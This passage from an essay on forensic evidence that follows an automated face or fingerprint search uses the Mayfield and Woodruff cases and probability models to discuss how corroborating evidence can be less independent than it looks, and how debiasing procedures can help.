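The findings matter for appeals because a court that rules a confession inadmissible can still uphold the conviction if it thinks the remaining evidence was strong enough. If the confession helped to produce that evidence, disregarding the confession doesn't remove its effect. The same could be true of a face match. Prosecutors can keep the match out of a trial and still call a witness who would have been less certain without it.

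That last step is an inference, because Hasel and Kassin tested confessions. Most people find it hard to believe that anyone would confess to a crime he didn't commit, so news of a confession probably sways a witness more than news of a computer match would. But some people may trust a computer more than they trust the police. Experiments with candidate lists provide more direct evidence. For example, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) found that details assigned at random changed how much the candidates seemed to resemble the culprit.

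### The fingerprint that led to Brandon Mayfield

The most thoroughly documented real example began with an automated search. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next.

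The FBI ran one of the prints through its database of millions, and the software returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print from the bag and decided that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. By 19 March, a second examiner had verified the identification, and a unit chief had reviewed it and agreed.

Mayfield was the wrong man. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprints were not in the database. The software had found the prints most like the one from the bag, as designed, and the database was so large that the nearest was extremely close. When other FBI examiners later identified Daoud, they used ten of the same points (places where a ridge ends or splits) that the first examiners had used to identify Mayfield.

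The Inspector General found that the examiners' backward reasoning also contributed to the mistake. After seeing a strong resemblance, they began to find features in the smudged print that weren't there, because they had seen them in Mayfield's clear print. They gave weight to tiny details such as pores, none of which matched Daoud's finger. Some of these details appeared on only one of the FBI's several copies of Mayfield's prints.

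The examiners also explained away differences between the print and Mayfield's finger. Under FBI rules, a single difference excludes a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The whole upper left part of the print didn't fit Mayfield's finger, so the examiners decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else. But the ridges ran smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides, which suggested one touch by one finger. Their other explanations were each plausible, but there were too many of them for a laboratory that required complete certainty.

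After the laboratory named Mayfield, FBI agents watched him around the clock. They tapped his communications and secretly searched his home and office under a law meant for foreign intelligence. They learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was an Egyptian immigrant, that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, and that he had contacts with suspected terrorists. They found nothing that linked him to the Madrid attacks. They had no record that he had travelled to Spain, and the FBI suggested in its affidavit to the court that he might have used a false name.

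The FBI learned about Mayfield's background after the laboratory had made its identification, so it probably doesn't explain the original mistake. The Washington Post's *Report links lawyer's religion to FBI's zeal* (2006) reported the Inspector General's conclusion that Mayfield's religion "was not the sole or primary cause" of the misidentification, but contributed to the FBI's reluctance to reconsider it. Officials had expected any suspect in the bombings to be a Muslim, as Mayfield was.

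The background also seemed to be stronger evidence than it was. Agents who can watch a man all day, search his house and study his clients have many chances to find something suspicious, much like the software in Pollanen's example, which would accept any 15 matches out of 1,000. Nobody would have connected a custody case in Portland with a bombing in Madrid without the fingerprint.

On 13 April the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had compared Mayfield's prints with the one from the bag and reported the result as "negativo". Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". It sent an examiner to Madrid on 21 April to explain the match, and the Spanish agreed to look again. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should first have learned the reasons for the disagreement, and then given the prints to an examiner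 who hadn't already taken a position.

In early May journalists began to ask about an American suspect. The FBI feared Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence, and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, a person a court can detain because their testimony may be important. He said the fingerprint wasn't his and he had no idea how it could have got there. On 17 May the court appointed an independent expert to review the identification, and on 19 May that expert agreed with the FBI. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's. Mayfield went home on 20 May after two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew its identification four days later and apologised.

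### Four examiners and one mistake

By 19 May, four experienced examiners had said that the print was Mayfield's. Their agreement would be very strong evidence if they erred independently. If each wrongly accepted one in 1,000 ordinary pairs of prints from different people, all four would accept the same wrong pair one time in a trillion.

But the software had picked Mayfield's print out of millions for its similarity, so this was not an ordinary pair. Suppose the print was close enough to deceive half of all competent examiners. Then four examiners would all be deceived one time in 16, even if none knew what the others thought. If the first examiner made up his own mind and the other three went along with him, all four would be wrong half the time.

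Assuming that examiners always recognise a true match, four agreeing verdicts have a combined likelihood ratio of a trillion in the first case, 16 in the second and 2 in the third, where the last three verdicts add nothing to the first.

The true figure in Mayfield's case is probably between the last two. The later examiners did look at the prints, but they knew what the laboratory had already decided. After the error was discovered, the FBI brought in an international panel of fingerprint experts, some of whom called the verification "tainted" for this reason. The Inspector General was more cautious and listed the verifier's lack of independence as a possible cause of the error, but the investigation could not establish that it was one. The court's expert came from outside the FBI, but he was reviewing an identification the FBI had already made, and he faced the same misleading resemblance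 between the prints as the FBI's examiners.

In April 2024 an Oregon court applied this reasoning to firearms evidence. According to Dror, it barred prosecutors from saying that a second examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them.

The FBI should have given the Spanish result more weight. It came from another laboratory, which had no earlier identification of Mayfield to defend. The unusual similarity between the prints could lead examiners to a false match, but it gave them no reason to reject a correct one. The Spanish rejection was therefore hard to explain unless the FBI's match was wrong or the Spanish had made an unrelated mistake.

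Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, treats the Mayfield case as a warning for forensic AI, and worries in particular that experts will defer to a machine's output and stop questioning it. Some members of the international panel blamed overconfidence in the search software, but the Inspector General considered and rejected that explanation. The case is therefore better evidence that people can bias each other's judgement after an automated lead than that they defer to a machine.

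### When it makes sense to focus on one suspect

Police can't investigate everyone equally, and critics of the research on tunnel vision say it treats sensible detective work as a disorder. Suppose one suspect has a 60% chance of being guilty and ten others have a 4% chance each. A detective with time to check only one should check the first. Psychologists have found that simple rules of thumb, which ignore much of the available information, often work well when time is short. The critics also complained that calls to stamp out tunnel vision came before anyone had tested it in real investigations.

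This is a fair defence of looking at one suspect first, if the checks could clear him. When police looked up Robert Dillon's number plates, they were focusing on him, and the result counted in his favour. In the Mayfield case, the FBI explained away each check that failed. It attributed the part of the print that didn't fit to another touch, took the missing travel record to mean a false name, and thought the Spanish examiners needed to hear its reasons. After a few such explanations, it is hard to say what could have cleared Mayfield.

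The defence also depends on how strong the lead is. A suspect with a 60% chance of being the culprit deserves most of a detective's time. But if a face search returns 50 people with a 1% chance each, and an analyst picks one of them from a blurred picture, the detective may well think he has a strong suspect when he doesn't.

Another objection is that files on exonerated people cover only investigations that ended badly. Detectives presumably also settled early on one suspect in many cases where he was guilty, but nobody collects those files to look for tunnel vision. The exoneration files can therefore show that tunnel vision accompanied wrongful convictions, but not how often it leads to them. Gould and Leo, who reviewed a century of research on wrongful convictions, describe tunnel vision and the other familiar errors as contributing sources rather than exclusive causes.

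Selection could also exaggerate the pattern that Kassin, Bogart and Kerner found. If an innocent man confessed but the witnesses and the laboratory made no errors, prosecutors may have dropped the case, and it would never have entered the files. The remaining false confessions would then appear alongside other errors even if confessions had no effect on other evidence.

One way around this problem is to include innocent people who were not convicted. Jon Gould and colleagues did this in the research that supplied the cases for *Pathways to Suspicion*. They compared 260 wrongful convictions with 200 cases in which an innocent defendant was acquitted or had the charges dropped. False confessions were about equally common in both groups. They seem to help bring innocent people to court but make little difference to whether they are convicted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a confession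 reliably contaminates everything that follows. Forensic errors did help distinguish the wrongful convictions from the other cases.

Experiments don't have this problem. Hasel and Kassin decided which witnesses would hear about a confession, so the way cases got into a file can't explain their results. Their results show that the effect is real, but a staged theft with nothing at stake for the witness can't show how large the effect is in a murder inquiry.

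### Counting the same evidence twice

Context can also make examiners more accurate. Most people who confess to crimes are presumably guilty, so an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing of a confession will usually lean the right way. Some forensic researchers therefore object to treating every such influence as an error. If knowing about the rest of the case helps an examiner get more answers right, that is a reason not to withhold it.

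Dror, Morgan and colleagues, in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, reply that the court will then count the same evidence twice. In their example, an examiner compares a bite mark with a suspect's teeth, knowing that DNA from the bite matched the suspect's. If that knowledge influences the examiner, the jury hears the DNA evidence once from the DNA expert and again, without realising it, through the bite-mark evidence. This double counting happens even if the suspect did bite the victim.

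A numerical example shows why greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If half of 100 suspects are guilty and a witness is right about 80% of them, she picks out 40 of the 50 guilty people and 10 of the 50 innocent ones. A fingerprint examiner has a smudged print in each case, and from the print alone he would be right 70% of the time.

If he doesn't know what the witness said, he will report a match for 28 of the 40 guilty people she picked and 3 of the 10 innocent ones. When both of them point to a suspect, the suspect is guilty in 28 of 31 cases, or 90%.

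Now suppose that the examiner knows the witness's answer and reasons perfectly. The witness is more reliable than his smudged print, so he should side with her whenever the two disagree. He will now be right 80% of the time. But he will report a match for all 50 people she picked, guilty or innocent, so his report can't change anyone's opinion about them.

| | Examiner doesn't know the witness's answer | Examiner knows it |
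|---|---|---|
| How often the examiner is right | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of guilt after the witness picks a suspect | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of guilt if the examiner then reports a match | 90% | 80% |

The examiner who knows more gives better answers but is less useful to the court. If the court hears that he is right 80% of the time and treats him as independent of the witness, it will be misled into putting the chance of guilt at 94%. The court also loses a warning, because the examiner who knew only the print would have disagreed with the witness in 19 of the 50 cases. In those cases the chance of guilt is 63%, lower than the 80% that the court would otherwise assume.

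A face match can replace the witness in this example. An examiner who defers to a good algorithm will be right more often than one who relies on his own reading of a bad picture, but his agreement adds no evidence beyond the algorithm's result.

Somebody has to put the evidence together, and Dror and colleagues would leave that to the detective, the jury or a forensic case manager, with each examiner reporting only on his own speciality. They accept that examiners need some information about a case to do their work, and that it isn't always obvious which information is relevant.

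## The view that independence comes in degrees and must be secured

Psychologists who design ways to control bias in forensic work mostly fall between these two views. They think evidence gathered after a lead usually adds something, though often less than it seems to. How much it adds depends on how many of the lead's possible errors it shares and on what the people who produced it already knew. Investigators can influence both by looking for evidence unrelated to a suspect's appearance and by deciding who hears about the lead and when.

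### When one testimony supports another

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen asked the underlying question in *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?* (1976). His answer, which he developed in a book the following year, starts from two testimonies that each favour a claim, and adds two conditions. If the claim is true, the first testimony must not make the second less likely. If the claim is false, the first must not make the second more likely:

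P(E2 | H, E1) ≥ P(E2 | H)

P(E2 | not H, E1) ≤ P(E2 | not H)

Conditionally independent evidence meets both conditions. A face comparison made after a face search probably fails the second, because an innocent look-alike is more likely than other innocent people to pass the comparison. Evidence that fails a condition can still add something, but the conditions no longer guarantee that it does.

Witnesses who agree are convincing partly because they had so many chances to disagree. Suppose one of 100 villagers committed a burglary, and each is equally likely to have done it. Two witnesses each have a 50% chance of having recognised the burglar, and a witness who didn't recognise him names a villager at random. After the first witness names a man, the chance that he did it is about 50%. If the second witness is asked who it was and names the same man, the chance rises to 99%.

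Suppose that police ask the second witness only whether it was that man, and that a witness who doesn't know says yes half the time. A yes raises the chance that it was him to just 75%. She is as good a witness as before, but a wrong answer is now far more likely to implicate the man already named. An AI lead often changes the question in the same way, from "who is this?" to "is this him?"

Philosophers disagree about how much weight such surprising agreement deserves, since a surprising claim also starts from a lower probability. Olsson objected to parts of Cohen's account and then rejected a defense of it. The calculation in the village example already includes the low starting probability.

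### Chains of evidence

David Schum, who studied reasoning in law and intelligence work, drew attention to the steps between a fact and a report of it. Before a payment record reaches a court, somebody has to find it, read it and decide that it refers to the suspect, and the evidence can be no stronger than those steps allow.

In the earlier example, the payment record exists for every culprit but for only one in 1,000 innocent candidates, so finding it raised the chance of guilt from 1% to 91%. Suppose the analyst who reads the records never misses a real one, but wrongly reports one for 1% of the people who have none. The likelihood ratio of her report is then about 91 instead of 1,000, and the chance of guilt rises only to 48%. If she knows whom the software picked, she may be more willing to accept a misspelt name or a partial card number, and might wrongly report a record for 5% of the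 people who have none. The ratio then falls to about 20, and the chance of guilt to 17%.

People's knowledge of a lead can therefore matter even for evidence as impersonal as a bank record. If the same analyst also reads the suspect's phone records, both items depend on her, so multiplying their likelihood ratios may overstate the strength of the combined evidence.

### A model of partly reliable sources

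In the early 2000s Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model of what a second report adds when nobody is sure that the sources are reliable. A simplified version appears in Claveau (2013), *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. It makes these assumptions:

- A source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source gives a positive report if H is true and a negative one if H is false.
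- An unreliable source's report has nothing to do with H. It is positive with probability a.
- Whether a source is reliable has nothing to do with whether H is true.

The likelihood ratio of one positive report is

(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))

Only an unreliable source can give a positive report when H is false, so the bottom line lacks the separate r that begins the top line. If r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 3. Two positive reports from sources whose reliability is unrelated have a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9.

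If one source gives both reports, the result depends on how unreliable sources behave. Bovens and Hartmann assumed that they answer at random each time, as if they were tossing a coin. The ratio for two positive reports is then

(r + a²(1 − r)) / (a²(1 − r))

which is 5 in this example. The second report helps because a source that answers at random might well have contradicted itself.

Sometimes a second report from the same source is even better than one from a new source. If r and a are both 0.1, two positive reports from one source have a ratio of about 12, against 4.5 for two separate sources. A source that was guessing would rarely give two positive reports, so the repetition is a sign that the source is reliable. The same source is better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than one half. This result contradicts the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports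 a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal.

Claveau thought that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. If an economist's data are misleading, repeating a calculation on them will give the same misleading answer. In 2011 physicists at the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, apparently travelling faster than light. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment would have convinced few people, because the likely explanation was a hidden fault that would have affected the new result too. A second team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so its result was partly independent. The official explanation was eventually a fault in OPERA's equipment.

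Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source always gives the same answer. A second positive report from it then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and two separate sources are always better than two reports from one source. A face search fits this version much more closely. If investigators run the same software on the same still and the same database, they will get the same look-alike.

Most real evidence falls somewhere between a new source and a repetition of the old one. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, gives the examples of witnesses who stood next to each other, and algorithms that run on the same hardware. A simple way to represent this is to let s be the chance that the second source shares the first one's state, whether reliable or stuck, and to treat the sources as unrelated otherwise. The likelihood ratio of the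 second positive report is then

(s + (1 − s)A) / (s + (1 − s)B)

where A and B are the chances of a positive report from a fresh source if H is true and if it is false. With r and a at 0.5, A is 0.75 and B is 0.25. The last column of the table starts from a lead with a 20% chance of being right.

| Chance that the second source shares the first one's state (s) | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Chance that H is true after it |
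|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 43% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

More sharing always means less weight here, and even a modest amount reduces the weight considerably. Claveau measured degrees of independence differently and found exceptions, where a little more independence weakened the case. They occurred in about 2% of the possible combinations of values, and only when a source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes argues that they come from inconsistencies in Claveau's measure, and they disappear under the one he proposes instead.

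### When a second success is bad news

Another exception, which concerns fairly good sources, is harder to dismiss. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish between using different sources and testing different consequences of a hypothesis. They show that testing a new consequence can support the hypothesis less than testing the old one again.

Their figures can describe a fingerprint examiner. A suspect has a 50% chance of being the burglar. A burglar has a 33% chance of leaving a usable print on the window and the same chance of leaving one on the safe, while an innocent man has a 1% chance for each. The examiner has a 75% chance of being reliable. If he isn't, there is a 33% chance that he always finds a match.

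When the examiner reports a match on the window, the chance of guilt rises from 50% to 79%. If he looks at the same print again and reaches the same conclusion, it stays at 79%. But if he then reports a match on the safe as well, it falls to 67%. Even a guilty man would leave usable prints in both places only about one time in nine, so two reported matches suggest that the examiner always finds a match.

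Each report alone would raise the chance of guilt, yet the second lowers it. *The corroboration paradox* (2013) discusses cases in which two items each support a claim but don't corroborate each other. The philosopher John Pollock argued that such cases are so improbable that people may assume corroboration until they have a reason not to. That may be sensible for evidence in general, but there is already a reason not to assume corroboration when the people gathering evidence about someone know that a lead identified that person.

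Gardiner (2023) gives a different account in *Corroboration*, arguing that corroborating evidence not only raises a probability but also eliminates ways the original evidence could have been wrong. Investigators can therefore test new evidence by asking which errors it would rule out. A second analyst who compares the same two faces can rule out a careless slip by the first but can't do much to rule out a look-alike, whereas a record that puts the suspect in another city can.

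### Procedures that protect judgement

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner first records what the evidence from the crime shows, and only then sees the suspect's sample. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting. Under this procedure, the examiners in the Mayfield case would have listed the features of the print from the bag before looking at Mayfield's fingerprint, so that they could not unknowingly copy details from one to the other. The FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in this order, and Dror cites a statement that it did so partly in response to the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning.

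The expanded method, which Dror developed with the psychologist Jeff Kukucka, covers any information that might sway a decision. Examiners receive only relevant facts, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant, and they document each change of mind. Dror would apply the method to detectives too, having them watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements.

Recording the examiner's opinion before they learn about the lead restores independence in only one of the four senses, independence of judgement, and only for that opinion. Anything the examiner concludes afterwards may be influenced by the lead.

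Blind verification restores independence of judgement between two examiners, because the second doesn't know what the first decided. But if a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess that the first found a match. The laboratory can prevent this by also sending some exclusions and inconclusive results.

For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the similarity scores and the candidates' criminal records from the analyst, and shuffling the list. Their case for shuffling rests partly on a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues gave examiners fingerprint candidates in random order. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

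An analyst who habitually favours the top candidate on a ranked list sides with the algorithm, so the two are likely to be wrong about the same person. Shuffling the list doesn't cure the habit, but it means the analyst favours somebody at random. Hiding the scores and the order makes the analyst's judgement independent of the algorithm's ranking and removes one source of shared error, though the analyst still knows that the software chose everyone on the list.

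Stewart and Kukucka also describe a less strict version, in which the system reveals the scores after the analyst has recorded a decision. The analyst may then change the decision, but the change is also recorded. They accept that this wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but it would let others see how far the scores had influenced the analyst.

Their last suggestion is to add faces of people who can't be guilty, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime, so that choosing one reveals a mistake. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of an ordinary candidate list as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Everyone on it is a possible suspect, so an analyst who picks the wrong face gets no sign of the mistake.

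Showing the candidate among known-innocent faces also reopens the question of whether the lead picked the right person. Suppose a second analyst checking one candidate judges correctly half the time and otherwise guesses. If she sees only that candidate and her guesses are split evenly between yes and no, her yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she sees the candidate among five equally similar known-innocent faces and guesses by picking one of the six at random, choosing the candidate has a ratio of 7, because most wrong guesses now fall on someone else.

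Known-innocent faces therefore restore some independence of errors, and some independence of judgement if the analyst doesn't know which faces are the controls. They also help investigators estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which they would otherwise have to guess. If analysts wrongly pick one of five controls in 10% of tests, they would pick an equally similar innocent candidate in roughly 2%.

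None of these measures gives evidence an independent origin, because the lead still prompted the search for it. Whether they make the evidence legally independent depends on the court or the rule. The Oregon order on firearms evidence allowed a jury to be told that a second examiner had verified a result only if the verification was blind.

### Whether the procedures work

Withholding information has better support than changing its order. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested both on 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. They read about a fictitious man imprisoned for raping a colleague, then scored his risk of reoffending on part of a standard scale, which uses facts such as age at release and previous convictions. The researchers then told everyone the correct result, a below-average risk, and asked whether their own assessment would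 be higher, lower or the same.

One group saw only the facts the scale required, and 48% of its members departed from the scale's result. A second group also read at the start about details the scale ignores, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, and 76% departed from the result. A third group read the same details after using the scale, and 72% departed. Almost all the departures in every group were upward.

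The irrelevant details clearly had an effect, and delaying them made little difference. The researchers calculated that the results were about 7.5 times more probable if the delay had no benefit than if it had one. When they left out the quarter of participants who had used the scale incorrectly, that figure fell to 2.75, which is fairly weak evidence. The first group's figure was 48% even though those people had read nothing irrelevant. Many of them seem to have already believed that sexual offenders are likely to reoffend, and controlling what is in the case file cannot remove that belief.

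Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride published a commentary arguing that the study gave too pessimistic a picture of the expanded method. Oberlader and Verschuere answered three criticisms in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). One was that the method calls for leaving irrelevant information out, not for presenting it later. They replied that leaving it out is often impossible in psychological assessments, where experts have little guidance about which facts are relevant. German law requires these experts to assess each offender's case individually.

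Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also pointed out that real assessors don't learn the correct score before giving an opinion. Oberlader and Verschuere agreed that this made the study less realistic, but they had wanted all their untrained participants to start from the same score. They also accepted that their design could not show how participants' thinking changed, and that they had not tested other parts of the method, such as recording changes of opinion.

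The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Both think that people should not see irrelevant information where this can be avoided. The trial counts against the narrower hope that an early unbiased look will protect an examiner's final opinion from what they learn later, but not against recording the early opinion and giving that one to the court.

*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) points to the same conclusion. The researchers asked people to decide how someone with a single gunshot wound had died, for example by suicide or homicide. Participants relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and those who saw the autopsy first changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances. They may have been right to, since one wound often can't show who fired the gun. Dror and colleagues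 suggest that order matters little when an autopsy reveals almost nothing or when it settles the question.

The best-known evidence for blind verification comes from a 2011 test of 169 fingerprint examiners, led by Bradford Ulery. Five examiners wrongly matched prints from different people. Checking their answers against those of other examiners, who had judged the same pairs independently, would have exposed all the false matches and most of the missed matches. That is encouraging, but false matches were rare in the test, and the Mayfield case shows that several experts can misjudge the same pair.

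Quigley-McBride and Gary Wells reported in 2018 that known-innocent samples can also help to control bias in forensic comparisons. Stewart and Kukucka recommend all of these measures for face searches, based on research in other fields. Their own experiment measured the bias but did not test any of the remedies.

### The resemblance remains

Blinding can't change how the person under examination was chosen. The volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues worked blind and still accepted many of the closest look-alikes. Blinding the four examiners in the Mayfield case would have stopped them from influencing one another, but it wouldn't have made the two prints any less alike.

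Using known-innocent faces as controls can reduce the problem, but only if they resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does. If the candidate is a near-double and the five controls are not, the second analyst might pick him in half of their wrong guesses. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 7 to 3, the same as without controls. The best controls would probably come from the search that produced the candidate, because the software would have selected them for the same resemblance.

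Otherwise, investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance at all. This is why some police forces require separate evidence before they show a witness a lineup. Auditors can similarly examine a random sample alongside the files the software flagged.

### Replies from both sides

Someone who thinks the origin of evidence is irrelevant can say that these precautions often waste money. Blind verification requires a second qualified examiner who hasn't discussed the case with the first, which is difficult for a small laboratory to arrange. Somebody also has to manage the file and decide who may see what. When a DNA profile is complete and clear, or a log either contains a number plate or doesn't, bias has little effect on how the evidence is read. This is a good argument for saving the strictest measures for blurred pictures, smudged prints and other evidence that people have to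 interpret.

Shuffling a candidate list gives the analyst more faces to check. In the Williams case each engine returned 243 candidates. An analyst with a ranked list can start with the most likely faces and stop early, but one with a shuffled list has to look at all 243. Stewart and Kukucka cite research which found that longer lists make people less accurate, and adding known-innocent faces makes a list longer still. A police force could get most of the benefit by shuffling only the top 20 or so, but it might miss a culprit further down.

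Hiding context can also make an examiner's own answers worse. Stewart and Kukucka call the argument for keeping context "dangerously misguided", and it fails for testimony, as the earlier example of the witness and the smudged print shows. The argument is stronger for a detective who has to decide whom to investigate next and needs the best guess from everything known so far. Recording the blind judgement first and then combining it with the rest of the file would serve both purposes, provided that the written record keeps the two separate.

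Someone who thinks leads contaminate what follows can object that the procedures can shield an examiner from the lead but not the detective who acts on it. The detective decides which records to request, which witnesses to visit and which samples to send to the laboratory, so even a fully blinded examiner sees only what he sends. The procedures may also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If two blind reviewers both accept a look-alike, the match can truthfully be described as independently verified, and a judge may not realise that the same resemblance misled them both.

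## Whether an eyewitness can confirm a face match

After a face search produces a name, police often put that person's photograph in a lineup and show it to a witness. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* describes this as the most common way US police use the technology. Although the witness was usually at the scene, they judge by the face, as the software does. If the software matched the wrong person because of a resemblance to the culprit, the witness may make the same mistake.

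In *Geiger v. State* (2017), a detective ran a face search on the photograph from a fake driving licence, and it led him to the defendant's real one. A Maryland appeal court saw no difficulty with this. It wrote that the search's "reliability does not matter", because the prosecution had not offered the search as evidence. The evidence that counted was the courtroom comparison of the two licence photographs.

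Rouse thinks this reasoning fails when the later evidence is also a judgement about a face. He compares a lineup to an experiment. If a witness picks somebody out, the best explanation is normally that the witness has seen that person before. After a face search, another explanation is that the person looks too much like the culprit for the witness to tell them apart. The software is designed to find such people, whom police used to come across only by bad luck.

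Garvie (2023) argues in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* that the algorithm and the officer who runs it have already done much the same job as an eyewitness, by choosing a match from an array of photographs. The witness then chooses again from a shorter list.

### How a look-alike wins a lineup

A US photo lineup usually has six pictures, one of the suspect and five of fillers, who are people the police know are innocent. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing wrong choices away from him. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who feels obliged to choose has a one in six chance of picking an innocent suspect. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Some background on Lineup Fairness* puts the risk at one in two if only the suspect and one filler fit the witness's description.

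A face search upsets this arrangement. The software picks out the closest faces among millions, and an analyst chooses one of them. An officer then finds five fillers by hand from a much smaller collection of photos. In the Williams case, a detective said the fillers came from "photos that we had saved". Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who gave expert evidence for Williams, thought it highly probable that he looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. Argueta and colleagues found that bigger databases supply closer look-alikes.

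If the face search returns the wrong person, the lineup will not include the culprit, because it has only one place for a suspect. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court observed that an array built around a mistaken match "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose".

A witness comparing six faces with a memory is tempted to choose the best likeness, which is the look-alike the software found. Police may have warned that the culprit might not be there, but a witness who knows the police have a video and a computer may not believe them. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* argues that faith in the technology makes witnesses less careful, because they think they are only confirming what it has already established. The psychologist Gary Wells told reporters for The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) that "of course they're going to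 pick him", and that police can "trick" a witness in this way without realising it.

This doesn't require a hint from anyone, so it can happen even if the officer showing the photographs doesn't know which one is the suspect's.

The same lineup can be a much better test when the lead did not come from the suspect's appearance. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, Fitzgerald (2026) considers whether an innocent man found through a fingerprint would look like the culprit. Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint resembled Ouhnane Daoud's, but that did not make their faces any more likely to look alike. Someone who had seen Daoud with the bag of detonators would have been no more likely to pick Mayfield from a fair lineup than to pick a filler. Fitzgerald therefore expects eyewitnesses to be less reliable whenever police suspected someone because of his appearance, whether through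 software, a composite sketch or a chance sighting in the street.

### Woodruff v. Oliver

On the evening of 29 January 2023, a man in Detroit reported that a gunman had taken his car, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know. When he dropped her off, she got into a black Tahoe, and the gunman got out of it.

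The next day a woman handed in the victim's stolen phone at a petrol station, where a camera recorded her. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, thought the woman matched the victim's description of his passenger, and sent stills from the video for a face search. The woman was wearing a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. She was also looking to one side, as the ACLU noted in its brief.

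On 2 February the search returned 73 candidates, and an analyst narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff. Two colleagues approved his choice. The court found nothing in the record to explain how he chose her.

The same day, police arrested a man driving the stolen car. They showed him a picture of the woman, and he said her name was Trinidad and they were Facebook friends. The victim had also begun to call her Trinidad. Trinidad might have been a nickname, but it came from two people who had met her, and the driver could apparently have led police to her profile.

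On 3 February another detective put Woodruff in a photo lineup with five fillers, using a 2015 booking photograph instead of the one the search had found. The victim chose Woodruff, explaining that he had been with the woman for "multiple hours", and said he was sure when the officer asked. He had also told police that he drank with the woman, thought she might have drugged him, and passed out.

The officer then looked at Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. The officer had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video, and she did not mention Woodruff's when she requested an arrest warrant on 4 February. A prosecutor approved the request and a magistrate signed the warrant.

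Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. The officer saw her in the detention centre and realised immediately that she could not be the woman in the video. The officer said she told her superior and the magistrate, and tried to reach the prosecutor. Woodruff was held until seven that evening and had contractions in custody. The charges remained in place until 7 March.

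The lineup compared Woodruff's face with the suspect's for a second time, and a look-alike's face was bound to be similar. Seeing the rest of her was enough to rule her out. Her lawyers pointed out that the officer could have driven to her house in fifteen minutes.

Woodruff sued the officer for false arrest, malicious prosecution and inflicting emotional distress. On 5 August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for the officer on every claim without a trial. A signed warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, so Woodruff had to show that the application was inadequate as written or that the officer had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered. Levy found neither. The officer had not known about the pregnancy, and there was no sign that she knew the photograph was eight years old. Levy thought leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent, but a tattoo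 can be too small or too faded to show on a video.

The ACLU had argued that the face search tainted the lineup, so the victim's choice could not justify an arrest. In April 2025 Woodruff told the court that she was not adopting this argument. US courts normally decide only the arguments that the parties make, so Levy did not decide whether the search had "improperly tainted the victim's consideration of the photo array". Levy discussed the ACLU's evidence with some sympathy and called the arrest troubling. In a footnote she added that the officer would probably have won anyway, because officials are immune from such claims unless earlier cases gave them fair warning, and nobody had cited one that did.

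Police could easily misread this result as approval for confirming a face match with a lineup. Levy left that question open.

### Three witnesses with less to add

Woodruff's accuser had at least spent hours with the woman he was trying to recognise. The witness against Robert Williams was a security contractor for the shop who was not there on the day of the theft. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the contractor knew about the theft only from the same poor surveillance video that had supplied the probe image. Anything missing or misleading in the image of the thief's face was therefore likely to affect both the software and the contractor. The video may also have shown the thief's build or walk, but a page of six faces doesn't test whether a witness recognises those.

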